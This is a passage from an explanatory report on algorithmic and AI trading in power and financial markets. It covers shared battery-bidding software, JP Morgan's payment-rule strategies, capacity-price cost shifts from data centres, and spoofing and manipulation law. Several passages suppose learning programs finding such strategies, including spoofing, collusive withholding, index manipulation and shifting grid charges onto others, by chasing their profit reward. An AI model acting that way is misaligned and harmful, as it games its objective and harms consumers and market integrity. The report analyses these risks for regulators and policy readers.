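The Australian Energy Regulator (AER), which enforces the market's rules, reviewed this software in August 2026. The AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) states that automated systems make the vast majority of changes to bids from batteries and renewable plants. It defines these as systems that follow a "pre-defined set of instructions or rules", so they need not involve learning. The AER sees many benefits in the software but thinks that using it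 without safeguards raises the risk of breaking the rules and could harm the market. Owners remain responsible for their bids even if another company's software makes them.

Some behaviour that worries the regulator may be lawful. In one quarter, the half-hourly price passed A$5,000 per megawatt-hour 54 times. The regulator then warned that some firms' last-minute bid changes might not be in consumers' interests, even if they were not "technically" against the rules, according to RenewEconomy's *Bad for consumers*.

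The best field evidence is in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026), which examines whether batteries with different owners compete less when they use the same software. Eschenbaum used company filings and public statements to link 42 batteries to 11 software providers. Two products, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, ran about two-thirds of these batteries' capacity.

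Batteries with the same provider tended to change their bids at the same times. This tendency grew stronger after July 2025, when the market operator began publishing how much energy each region's batteries held. The table shows how closely the timing of bid changes matched, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

| Pair of batteries | Before July 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
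| Same provider, same region | 0.216 | 0.354 |
| Same provider, different regions | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different providers, same region | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Different providers, different regions | 0.050 | 0.035 |

AEMC staff had warned against publishing information that would reveal how much energy competitors could store. But the new data also seem to have helped owners bid better. The share of sampled bids that owners could have improved by at least a dollar by rearranging their energy offers fell from 21.7 to 8.8 per cent.

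Programs that share a forecast will react alike even if each serves only its own customer, so matching bids don't prove collusion. Eschenbaum therefore looked for times when a battery gave up profit in a way that helped other owners. In a hypothetical example, a battery is selling 50 MW at $100 per MWh and has another 20 MW priced too high to sell. Its stored energy would be worth $70 per MWh later. Selling the extra 20 MW for an hour would lower the price to $98, so the owner would make $560 on the new sales and lose $100 on the old ones. An independent owner should sell, because it would gain $460 overall. But if another owner's battery with the same software is selling 250 MW, that owner would lose $500, so a program that counted both owners' profits equally would not sell the extra 20 MW.

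Eschenbaum tested 49,481 possible changes to evening bids in this way, rerunning the auction each time with a close copy of the real system. Some owners held back when selling would have reduced the profits of other customers of the same provider, as if the software gave those profits almost as much weight as the owner's own. This pattern appeared when the provider ran between about 30 and 70 per cent of the battery capacity priced near the market price. There was no sign of it below 30 per cent, and above 70 per cent there were too few cases with different owners to tell.

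Ordinary market power can't easily explain this result. Eschenbaum repeated the test with 500 made-up groups of batteries from other providers, matched by number and capacity, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups did. But the study depends on estimates of what stored energy was worth to each owner, and private contracts could have given some owners other reasons to hold back.

The study also didn't examine how the software came to bid this way. The providers may have designed it to, or it may be a side effect of shared forecasts and settings. Tesla's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) says owners configure Autobidder to suit their business objectives and appetite for risk. A learning program could produce similar behaviour. In a 2023 simulation by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, cited by Eschenbaum, independent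 learning programs ran storage in a seemingly collusive way. But there is no documented case of a real battery's software learning to do this.

Withholding costs consumers an estimated A$5.5 million a year, roughly a third of what an average 100 MW battery earned in 2024. This is very small for a market that supplies most Australians. However, the estimate leaves out six days with long spells of extreme prices, when withholding could have cost consumers the most. The cost could also grow, because batteries made up 46 per cent of the capacity waiting to connect to the grid in late 2025.

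### How JP Morgan exploited the payment rules

Bidders in a power market can earn more from its payment rules than from its prices. Between September 2010 and November 2012, staff at JP Morgan's energy trading business used 12 bidding strategies that brought in, or were meant to bring in, payments far above market prices. Most targeted the California market and the rest the Midwest. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale power markets, described the strategies in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013).

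The bank controlled old gas plants in California that usually cost more to run than the market price of $30 to $35 per megawatt-hour. If the grid operator scheduled a plant a day ahead, California's rules guaranteed the plant at least its asking price for running at minimum output. The asking price could be up to twice the plant's estimated cost. The bank asked about $90 per megawatt-hour for the minimum output and offered to pay the operator $30 for each megawatt-hour it took above that level.

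Suppose a plant offers 90 megawatt-hours at $90 each and another 135 at minus $30 each. The total is $4,050 for 225 megawatt-hours, or $18 each, so the scheduling software rates the plant as cheap. The next day, the bank's new bids often led the operator to cut the plant back to its minimum output. The operator then owed $90 for each megawatt-hour of that output, and the formula let the bank keep the market revenue for the same electricity. The table shows one plant's results for 22 September 2010.

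| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue at market prices | $71,962 |
| Gas and operating costs | −$106,567 |
| Extra payment under the rules | $159,987 |
| Profit before rent | $125,382 |

In October 2010, staff gave executives a projection that the strategy could bring in $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018, after costs. They also tried others, with mixed results:

| Market and date | What the bank bid | What happened |
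|---|---|---|
| Midwest, October 2010 | Low prices for Sunday night, then $1,000 for most of Monday; minimum running time raised from 4 to 20 hours | An operator stepped in; otherwise the bank would have collected about $2.5 million for $123,000 of gas |
| Midwest, February 2011 | About $10 in odd-numbered hours and up to $178 in even-numbered ones | The system blocked the extra payments, and the bank lost $139,000 that day |
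| California, April to June 2011 | −$30 for the end of one day, then $999 from midnight to 2 a.m. | Plants can't stop at once, so the operator paid $999 while they slowed down; the market price was about $12 |

FERC's investigators concluded that the bank had tested its strategies, studied how the operators' software responded, and could then usually predict the results. A reinforcement learning program learns in much the same way. If its reward were the money paid by the operator, that reward would not distinguish a fair price from a payment meant to protect honest generators. But people designed these bids, and there is no documented case of a learning system exploiting a power market's payment rules like this.

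The market operators' monitors noticed and reported the pattern, and the operators asked for emergency rule changes four times. Yet the bank started ten of the 12 strategies after the investigation had begun. It still had a reason to look for new loopholes after one was blocked, and a program trained to make a profit would also keep searching for them.

The bank settled in July 2013 without admitting or denying that it had broken the rules. It paid a $285 million penalty and gave up $125 million in alleged profits. Of that money, $124 million went back to California's electricity customers, according to California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013). The investigators had concluded that the bank intended to collect the inflated payments. It would be harder to reach that conclusion about a program.

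### Oil, gas and crop futures

There is much less evidence about AI in commodity futures. No documented case from 2025 or 2026 shows a learning system cornering or squeezing an oil, gas or crop market. In August 2026, the European Union's agency for energy regulators (ACER, 2026) explained how it was adapting its surveillance to the growing use of algorithms in wholesale energy trading. Like Australia's regulator, it describes these algorithms as programs that follow instructions set in advance.

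ACER had 453 suspected breaches under review at the end of June 2026, though ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) notes that some cases close without a penalty. *REMIT Quarterly* recently reported that Hungary's regulator fined Hungaro Energy for gas market manipulation, and that Spain's fined Enet Energy €1 million for trying to manipulate gas prices on eight occasions in 2023. ACER's summaries attribute neither case to a learning system.

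Learning to corner a market by trial and error would also be hard for a program. Chicago wheat futures have only five delivery months a year, and each failed attempt could cost millions. A simulator would need to model warehouses, railways and farmers' decisions, which most trading simulators leave out. An LLM agent's training data may already include accounts of famous corners, but the agent would still need a lot of money and somewhere to store the goods.

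### What holds these strategies back

Delivery is the oldest defence against a corner. In the wheat example, the trader ends up with 9 million bushels that cost $6 each. If selling them pushes the price down to $5, the trader loses $9 million of the $16 million gain. If the high price also attracts another 5 million bushels by rail, the people who sold the contracts have to buy back contracts for only 3 million bushels. The trader then makes $6 million from them but loses $14 million reselling 14 million bushels, for a net loss of $8 million.

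Exchanges can also change the rules while trading is under way. The Hunt brothers, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, bought huge amounts of silver, and the price reached almost $50 an ounce in January 1980. The exchanges restricted new purchases, and by late March the price had fallen to about $11.

Position limits, which cap how many contracts one trader can hold, make a corner harder to start. US regulators generally set the limit for the delivery month at no more than a quarter of the goods available for delivery. In the example, this would allow 450 contracts, a claim on 2.25 million bushels. The sellers could deliver nearly all of that from the 2 million bushels the trader doesn't own.

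These defences do little to stop a power company from withholding a plant for an hour, because the company needs no large position and has nothing to sell off afterwards. Electricity markets rely more on price caps and monitors. When full power lines leave a plant with few competitors, some US grid operators automatically replace its high offer with an estimate of its costs.

New competitors also limit market power. If someone added a 20 MW battery offering power at $50 to the auction example, withholding the $40 plant would raise the price only to $50, and A would make $1,800 instead of $4,200. In Texas, many new batteries entered the market for services that keep the grid stable, which cut battery owners' revenue from those services by nearly 90%, according to pv magazine's *Battery energy storage revenues for ancillary services fall nearly 90% in ERCOT* (2025). Fluence, which sells bidding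 software, argues that having more firms in control of batteries makes market power less likely, but RenewEconomy's *Charge, discharge, dominate* argues that battery owners are increasingly copying the tactics of the large fossil-fuel generators.

Fluence's argument also assumes that different owners bid independently. Eschenbaum found that 83 per cent of the benefit from holding back went to batteries owned by other firms, so a monitor who checked only battery ownership would have missed it. The AER now suggests that owners keep records of the inputs, logic and result of each automated bid, but this is not yet binding.

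## Electricity costs passed on to other people

A power company raises the price of electricity when it withholds a plant's output, but a large customer can also raise it just by buying more, even without market power or any wish to affect the price. Data centres and cryptocurrency mines do this whenever their computing earns more than it costs them, because they don't pay the increase in other people's bills.

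### Waste and transfers

An externality is an uncompensated effect of an activity on people who take no part in it. Some externalities destroy value, while others only move money from one group to another.

Suppose a data centre's owner earns $1,000 from an hour of computing and pays the $600 it costs to generate the electricity used. In one case, smoke from the power plant does $700 of damage to the neighbours' health and crops. In the other, there is no smoke, but the data centre's demand raises the neighbours' electricity bills by $700.

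| Who gains or loses | Smoke | Higher bills |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre's owner | +$400 | +$400 |
| Neighbours | −$700 | −$700 |
| Power plant owners | $0 | +$700 |
| Everyone together | −$300 | +$400 |

The neighbours lose the same amount whether the computing raises their bills or causes smoke. Higher bills transfer money to the plant owners, who receive every dollar that the neighbours lose. The smoke is a waste because it does more damage than the computing is worth to its owner, so people as a whole would be better off without the computing. Most spending on the speed race between trading firms is also wasteful, since the engineers could have built something useful instead.

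Economists usually see waste as a stronger reason to intervene than transfers. But transfers can be unfair, particularly when poor households pay more and shareholders gain. They also cause a little waste if high prices lead people to turn off heating that is worth more to them than the electricity costs to generate.

### A capacity auction

A grid needs enough power plants for the hottest and coldest days, but a plant that runs only on those days may not earn enough from selling electricity to stay open. Some grid operators therefore hold capacity auctions, which pay plants to be available. The operator forecasts peak demand, adds a safety margin and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every accepted plant gets the same price, in dollars per megawatt-day, and electricity users pay it through their bills.

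In the example below, existing users need 100,000 MW. A company then connects data centres that need another 5,000 MW, and the price rises from $50 to $250.

| Yearly payments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Existing users | $1.825 billion | $9.125 billion |
| Newcomer | | $456 million |
| Total to plant owners | $1.825 billion | $9.581 billion |

Existing users pay an extra $7.3 billion, which is 16 times what the newcomer pays. For each megawatt it needs, the newcomer pays about $91,000 a year and adds $1.46 million to other people's costs. If its computing earns $500 million a year before the capacity charge, it makes a $44 million profit, so it has good reason to connect.

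Little of this is waste. Suppose the extra 5,000 MW comes from plants whose owners need between $50 and $250 per megawatt-day to keep them available, averaging $150. Keeping the plants available then costs about $274 million a year, which the newcomer's payment more than covers. The existing users get no additional capacity for their $7.3 billion, so all of it is a transfer to plant owners.

High prices can also help by encouraging companies to build plants. If new plants brought the price back down to $100, existing users would pay only $1.8 billion a year more than at the start. But if nobody can build in time and there are no spare plants, the newcomer uses up part of the safety margin and everyone faces a higher risk of blackouts, a loss that isn't matched by extra income for plant owners.

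### Cryptocurrency mines in New York State

Bitcoin miners run computers that race to solve puzzles, and the winner receives new coins. The system issues coins at a nearly fixed rate regardless of how many computers compete, so extra mining mostly changes who gets them.

*When cryptomining comes to town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023) measures the effect of mining on electricity bills in New York State outside New York City and Long Island. To separate this effect from other influences on electricity prices, such as cold weather, the researchers used the price of bitcoin. When bitcoin's price rises, miners want more electricity, but households and small businesses have no reason to use more. A 10 per cent rise in bitcoin's price went with a rise of about 1.4 per cent in local wholesale electricity prices. The method assumes that nothing else linked the two prices, though the researchers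 got similar results using only month-to-month changes.

Cryptocurrency mining cost households an estimated $204 million a year, or $88 each, and small businesses $92 million, or $168 each. Towns with mines collected almost $40 million more in tax, about 14 per cent of the combined cost.

Most of that loss was probably a transfer to electricity producers. In the main estimate, households cut their use by only 0.7 per cent when the price rose by 10 per cent. On a $100 bill, that rise costs a household nearly $10, of which only about 4 cents is waste from going without electricity. Even if households cut back four times as much, the waste would be about 15 cents. Benetton and colleagues put the producers' gain at $62 million or more by assuming a profit margin of 15 per cent on their extra revenue. The real gain is likely to be much larger, because charging more for electricity they would have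 sold anyway adds nothing to producers' costs. However, the producers' shareholders may live far from the towns with the mines, and the estimates leave out pollution.

Cryptocurrency mining may have hurt local economies more in China, where provinces fixed electricity prices, so extra demand led to shortages instead of higher bills. After mines arrived in inland cities, investment fell by 19 per cent and wages by 10 per cent compared with similar cities, which suggests that the mines took electricity from businesses that would have employed more people. This evidence is weaker because miners chose where to go and the researchers had to find the mines through news reports.

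### Texas payments for switching off

Miners can stop their computers within minutes, and in Texas they can earn money by doing so. Riot Platforms, a bitcoin mining company, reported $31.7 million in credits for August 2023, when a heatwave raised electricity prices. It mined 333 bitcoins that month, worth about $9 million.

About $24 million of the credits came from electricity that Riot had bought in advance at a fixed price and gave up when the market price was much higher. The rest came mainly from programmes that pay large users to be ready to cut their demand. If a mine has bought 500 MW at $40 per megawatt-hour and the market price reaches $1,000, it earns $480,000 by switching off for an hour.

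When the mine switches off during a shortage, it frees electricity for users who need it more. But this only removes demand that the mine had added, so the grid is in much the same position as if the mine had never opened. Texans benefit overall if the mine's steady purchases at other times help to pay for power plants and lines that would not otherwise exist. If not, other customers are partly paying the mine to relieve a shortage it helped to cause.

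### Data centres and capacity prices in PJM

PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its capacity price has risen more than tenfold since the auction for 2024/25. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the prices and totals below. The last column comes from estimates by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. It compared each auction's result with the result it would have had without existing and forecast data centres.

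| Year of delivery | Price per MW-day | Total | Part due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

PJM held the last of these auctions in July 2026. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $29.4 billion of the four auctions' total cost, or 46 per cent, to data centres. Even without data centres, the 2025/26 auction would have cost about $5.4 billion, more than twice as much as the year before.

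Data centres' share of the total has fallen even though data centre demand in PJM's forecasts rose from about 7,900 MW to 21,500 MW. The main reason is probably a temporary price cap, which the last three auctions all reached. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, cites the monitor's estimate that data centres raised the cost of the 2027/28 auction by 65.5 per cent. Without the cap, data centres would have raised it by 283 per cent.

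Most of the extra money was a transfer, at least in the short term. In the 2026/27 auction, data centres raised payments by 82.1 per cent but the amount of capacity by only 0.7 per cent, or about 930 MW. Even at the full auction price, that capacity cost $112 million of the extra $7.3 billion. The rest went on higher prices for capacity that PJM would have bought anyway.

High prices have not yet brought in many new plants. The July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 MW from new plants and improvements to existing ones, and PJM ended up 6,831 MW short of its target. PJM says the shortfall increases risk but won't necessarily lead to blackouts. Lahvis and colleagues cite a finding that new gas plants waited an average of 7.4 years between applying to connect and having an agreement in force. They also blame scarce equipment, slow permits and uncertainty about future auction rules.

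Some electricity users may be paying for data centres that nobody will build. Utility Dive, an energy news site, reports that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the 2027/28 auction was for data centres that did not exist yet. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's electricity customers, argued that the utilities' forecasts for PJM alone matched other forecasters' figures for the whole country. At about $30 billion per gigawatt, the 32 gigawatts the utilities forecast for 2028 would cost almost $1 trillion. Lahvis and colleagues report that in summer 2025 demand from large users was 12 to 14 per cent above forecast in two areas, but in three others the forecast demand never appeared.

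The auction totals also overstate what users pay, because some have their own plants or long-term contracts at other prices. In the first half of 2026, the wholesale cost of electricity in PJM was $114.50 per megawatt-hour, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics estimated it would have been $103.40 without data centres' effect on capacity prices. Of the $38 increase, $23 came from the price of electricity itself. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, says data centres have also pushed up that price and the cost of power lines, but his auction estimates don't include those effects.

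### If a program chose where and when to compute

People, not autonomous traders, chose the sites and signed the contracts, and trading is only one of many uses of data centres. The rise in PJM's capacity price doesn't count as destabilising a market, since news about supply and demand explains it. The evidence mainly supports the premise that some lawful ways of making money harm other people. It does little to show whether an AI system would discover such strategies, because a company needs no special insight to connect a data centre where electricity is cheap.

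Benetton and colleagues quote the finance chief of a cryptocurrency mining company that owned a power plant, who said the company sold electricity or mined with it, "whichever is more profitable at any given time". A program could make the same choice every few minutes at dozens of sites.

When the program would run a job depends heavily on the electricity price its owner pays. Suppose a job needs 100 MW for an hour and can run at 6 p.m., when electricity costs $200 per megawatt-hour to generate, or at 3 a.m., when it costs $30. Waiting saves $17,000 in generating costs, but the delay costs the owner $5,000. If the owner pays the hourly price, the program waits. If the owner pays a flat $80 at all hours, waiting saves the owner nothing, so the program runs the job at 6 p.m., for a net waste of $12,000. A human manager with the same contract would have the same incentive, but might not bother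 to act on it for every job.

A more capable program could also get better at avoiding charges. Texas divides much of the cost of its long-distance power lines according to demand in four 15-minute periods a year, the peaks of June, July, August and September. In an invented example, the lines cost $4 billion a year and demand at those peaks averages 80,000 MW, so each megawatt costs $50,000. An operator that predicts the peaks and switches off its 1,000 MW data centre for those four periods, an hour in total, saves $50 million a year. The existing lines still cost the same, so other users pay the $50 million. If lower peaks mean that Texas needs fewer new lines, everyone gains later. Large users already try to predict these peaks, and training a program only to cut its owner's costs would reward it for learning to do the same.

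Programs could also interfere with each other, as traders with similar models do. If 50 data centres of 100 MW each pick the same cheap hour, demand jumps by 5,000 MW and electricity may no longer be cheap in that hour.

### Whether large users can lower other people's bills

Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so a new user can lower everyone's bills by helping to pay it. Suppose the lines in a region cost $2 billion a year and carry 20 million megawatt-hours, or $100 per megawatt-hour. A data centre that uses another 5 million megawatt-hours without needing new lines cuts the cost to $80. If it needs new lines costing $600 million a year, the cost rises to $104.

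A data centre that can slow down at peak times is much less likely to need new lines and plants. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that US grids could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand with their existing plants if the new users cut their yearly electricity use by an average of 0.25 per cent. The estimate covers only plant capacity, not whether power lines can reach the users. Many data centre owners may also refuse to switch off expensive chips, even for a few hours.

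### Rules that make large users pay

Special tariffs can protect other customers from the cost of building lines for a data centre that closes early or never opens. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator ordered new data centres above 25 MW in AEP Ohio's area to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they request, even if they use less. AEP Ohio later said that requests to connect had fallen from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many of the earlier requests were speculative. Texas passed a law in 2025, Senate Bill 6, that requires many new users of 75 MW or more to be ready to cut their demand in an emergency. The law also requires the state's regulator to review how it charges for power lines.

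Tariffs like Ohio's don't solve the problem in the capacity auction, where a new customer raises the price for everyone even if it pays all its own bills. PJM's main response has been the price cap, which followed an agreement with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. PJM estimated that without the cap, the July 2026 auction would have cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion and secured only about 77 MW more. That estimate is based on the offers sellers actually made, so it doesn't account for plants that companies might have built in the hope of higher prices.

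In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Bowring says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). He wants data centres to arrange their own power plants where they can, and PJM to hold separate auctions with 15-year contracts for the rest.

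In the example with 100,000 MW of existing demand, a separate auction would keep existing users' price at $50. If new plants needed $400 per megawatt-day, the newcomer would pay $730 million a year instead of $456 million. It would probably stay away, because its computing earns only $500 million. Losing the newcomer would be wasteful if existing plants could have served it for $274 million, so protecting people from a transfer can cause waste. This risk matters less in PJM, because the July auction left only about 1,300 MW of offers unused. A separate auction would not protect existing users if data centres could use it to buy up existing plants, because that would leave less capacity for everyone else.

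PJM has chosen a one-off "backstop" auction to fill the shortfall. When it sought FERC's approval for the plan, it said success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026). FERC approved only part of the plan in September because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess' as country's largest grid operator delays power auction*, 2026).

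PJM still planned to hold its next regular auction in December 2026. In November, Bowring's company and several states' consumer advocates asked PJM to delay the auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast*).

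## Law and trading limits when nobody intended harm

Companies that raise other people's bills by connecting data centres to PJM's grid are not breaking the law, whereas a trader who moves a price may well be, because most countries ban market manipulation. But many of these bans apply only to people with a guilty state of mind, and AI traders might cause harm that nobody intended.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

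The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962, distinguishes four guilty states of mind. The table applies them to the bond fund manager in the earlier example, whose program earns more by selling fast because fast selling makes slumps more likely.

| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wants the result | She sets the program to cause slumps |
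| Knowledge | She is practically certain of the result, whether or not she wants it | A test shows that the program causes slumps, and she keeps running it |
| Recklessness | She is aware of a serious risk and takes it without good reason | She suspects the program but turns down a colleague's offer to test it |
| Negligence | She is unaware of a risk that a careful manager would have noticed | She never checks when the program makes its money |

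A manager who took every reasonable precaution and still missed the problem has none of the four mental states. The manager who turned down the test may be held to have known about the problem, because US courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court applied this to people who believe something is very probably true and deliberately avoid finding out.

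A trading program has no state of mind in law, so courts look for a person's. In 2017 a program owned by B2C2, a cryptocurrency trading firm, sold ether at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange Quoine. Whether the trades stood depended partly on what B2C2 had known about the buyers' mistake. In 2020 Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer had known and believed. This made sense because the program followed fixed rules that he had written, but the author of a Q-learning program may have no idea what strategy it will learn.

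### What US law requires

The traditional manipulation offence in US futures markets is hard to prove because the authorities must show that a trader could influence the price, intended to make it artificial and succeeded. An artificial price is one that genuine supply and demand would not have produced. In 2018 the CFTC lost a case against the trading firm DRW, whose bids had raised the daily settlement price of a futures contract it owned. The judge accepted that the firm honestly thought the contract was worth more, and found no proof that the price was artificial.

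Under other US rules, recklessness is enough for liability. A CFTC rule from 2011 bans fraud and fraud-based manipulation, whether reckless or intentional. The CFTC modelled it on Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud. Most federal appeals courts also apply Rule 10b-5 to recklessness, though the Supreme Court has never settled the point. Courts usually require an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates an obvious danger. FERC's equivalent rule for power markets, which its investigators applied to JP Morgan's bids, also covers recklessness.

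The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added two specific bans for futures. One forbids spoofing, which requires an intent to cancel the order. The other forbids "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading in the closing period, when many contracts get their settlement price. For securities, a 1934 law forbids trading that moves a price if the purpose is to get others to buy or sell. The SEC can bring some civil claims over sales of securities by showing negligence, but the conduct must still work as a deception.

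That last condition is a serious obstacle in the bond example, where every sale is genuine. US courts disagree about whether a trader's purpose alone can make genuine trades manipulation. If only the purpose makes a trade illegal, the same trade is legal when made by a program whose owner had no such purpose.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines manipulation mainly by its effects. It covers any trade, order or other behaviour that is likely to give a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or to hold a price at an abnormal or artificial level. It expressly includes orders from algorithms. A regulator can fine a firm without proving that anybody meant to mislead, although EU law requires member states to make manipulation a crime only when it is serious and intentional.

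A firm can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. The owner of a learning program could find this defence difficult to use, because she can explain why she bought the program but perhaps not why it placed a particular order.

REMIT, the EU's regulation on wholesale energy markets, uses a similar definition of manipulation for electricity and gas. Guidance from ACER, the energy regulators' agency, treats some withholding of power plants as manipulation, so REMIT could apply to a program that learned to do this, as in the earlier auction example. A charge of attempted manipulation still requires intent. Since 2024, REMIT has also required firms that trade by algorithm to have risk controls and to tell regulators that they trade this way.

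Focusing on effects removes the need to prove intent, but makes it more important to decide when a signal is false or a price artificial. If the bond program sells $100 million of bonds in an hour, it sends a true signal that somebody wants to sell that much that quickly. A regulator might call the resulting price abnormal, but a pension fund selling in a hurry could cause the same fall. The usual way to distinguish the two cases is to ask why each seller sold.

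### Michael Coscia's decoys

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was the first person to be tried and convicted under the US spoofing ban. In the earlier wheat market example, with a bid of $5.99 and an ask of $6.01, his method would have worked roughly like this. A program offers to buy ten contracts at $5.99, then places very large orders to sell just above $6.01. The large orders make other traders think the price is about to fall, and one of them sells ten contracts to the program at $5.99. The program immediately cancels the large orders and repeats the trick in reverse, using large orders to buy to help it sell the ten contracts at $6.01. It makes $1,000 in under a second.

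Coscia made about $1.4 million this way over roughly ten weeks in 2011. A jury convicted him of fraud and spoofing in 2015. He was sentenced to three years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2017.

Coscia argued that honest traders cancel most of their orders too. The court replied that honest traders are willing to have their orders filled under some conditions. Coscia's programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act as decoys. The program cancelled them automatically after a fraction of a second, or as soon as another trader accepted part of one. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36 per cent of his small orders led to trades, compared with 0.08 per cent of his large ones.

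Coscia's trading was misuse, and the legal case was easy because he had explained his plan to a witness. Byrd's Q-learning program, described earlier, learned to spoof from its profits alone. If a firm ran such a program without realising what it did, investigators would find trading statistics similar to Coscia's but no instruction to build decoys, so they would have good evidence of the spoofing but little evidence that the firm intended it.

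### Jane Street in India

In July 2025, India's market regulator, SEBI, accused Jane Street, a large US trading firm, of manipulation (National Stock Exchange of India circular, *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street*, 2025). This case is harder because the firm carried out the trades in question instead of cancelling them.

Most of the allegations concern the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares. Options on the index pay out according to where it closes on the day they expire. On 17 January 2024, an expiry day, turnover in these options was 353 times turnover in the shares, after adjusting for how strongly options respond to the index. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options. A trader could therefore influence the index by trading in the much smaller share market and profit on options.

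| 17 January 2024 | Shares and futures | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Until 11:47 a.m. | Jane Street buys ₹43.7 billion | It builds a position that gains if the index falls, equivalent to selling ₹321 billion of shares |
| Rest of the day | It sells ₹53.7 billion | It closes part of the position and lets the rest expire |
| Result | Loses ₹0.6 billion | Gains ₹7.3 billion (about $88 million) |

SEBI alleges that the morning purchases propped up the index, so that Jane Street could bet against it at good prices, and that the afternoon sales then pushed it down. SEBI found the same pattern on 14 other days. It alleges that on six more days the firm traded heavily towards the close to move the index in favour of options it already held. SEBI put the unlawful gains on all 21 days at ₹48.4 billion.

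Jane Street denies manipulation. It told SEBI in 2024 that the trades were meant to "manage overall delta" (its exposure to moves in the index), and told its staff in July 2025 that they were basic index arbitrage. If options imply a higher price for the index than the shares do, an arbitrageur buys the shares and uses options to sell the index. Jane Street's morning trades went in those directions.

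In ordinary arbitrage, however, the two sides are about equal, whereas Jane Street's options position was 7.3 times as large as its purchases. Most of that position was a bet that the index would fall. Such a bet is legal by itself, and bad results from India's largest private bank had given traders a reason to make it. The question is whether the firm traded shares to make the bet more profitable.

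SEBI's strongest evidence on this is the repetition, the firm's share of trading (15 to 25 per cent in nearly every stock that morning) and the firm's losses on the shares and futures. Its measure of price impact is much weaker. SEBI added up how far each of the firm's purchases was above the previous trade, and concluded that the firm had pushed the index up by about 49,000 points that morning while everyone else pushed it down by slightly more. The index itself stood at only about 47,000. This method counts a rise every time the firm buys at the ask after someone else sells at the bid, even if neither price changes.

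Jane Street's lawyer argued at the tribunal hearing its appeal that the index shares had risen while the firm was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). Kochuveedan (2026) reports in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* that the firm also pointed to earlier reviews by the exchange and by SEBI itself that had found no manipulation.

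In its latest ruling, on 9 December 2026, the tribunal told SEBI to give Jane Street more documents, according to VCCircle's *SAT asks SEBI to share more documents with Jane Street* (2026). The tribunal has not decided whether the firm manipulated anything. SEBI said in October that it was still investigating, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI lifted its trading ban after the firm deposited $567 million, but Jane Street is staying out of India's markets until its name is cleared.

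SEBI inferred intent on the "preponderance of probability", meaning it thought intent more likely than not. One rule it used applies to people who "knowingly" create a misleading appearance of trading. Another does not mention knowledge and covers any act that amounts to manipulating a price, although India's Supreme Court has described manipulation as a deliberate attempt to interfere with the market. SEBI also wrote that "the JS Group and its trading systems were aware" that they were distorting prices. That wording does little harm when people designed the systems, but it would hide the main difficulty if a system had learned the strategy itself.

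### If a learning program had found the strategy

A program rewarded for its total profit could have good reason to learn the strategy SEBI describes. The options position was worth ₹321 billion, so the index had to fall by only 0.2 per cent to cover the day's loss on shares and futures. The strategy needs only two linked markets, one much more liquid than the other, whereas the round trips discussed earlier need an unusual market-impact curve. The allegation closely fits Wellman and Rajan's early worry that a capable arbitrage program might create price gaps as well as find them.

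The table shows how the main rules might apply if a program had learned Coscia's strategy or the one Jane Street is alleged to have used. No court has decided such a case, so the answers are uncertain.

| Rule | State of mind required | If the owner had no idea | If she suspected and didn't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban | Intent to cancel | Probably not liable | Probably not, unless a court treats her ignorance as knowledge |
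| US futures price manipulation | Intent to make the price artificial | Not liable | Probably not liable |
| US fraud rules for futures and securities | Intent or recklessness | Not liable | Possibly liable |
| US ban on disorderly trading at the close (futures) | Intent or recklessness | Not liable | Quite possibly liable |
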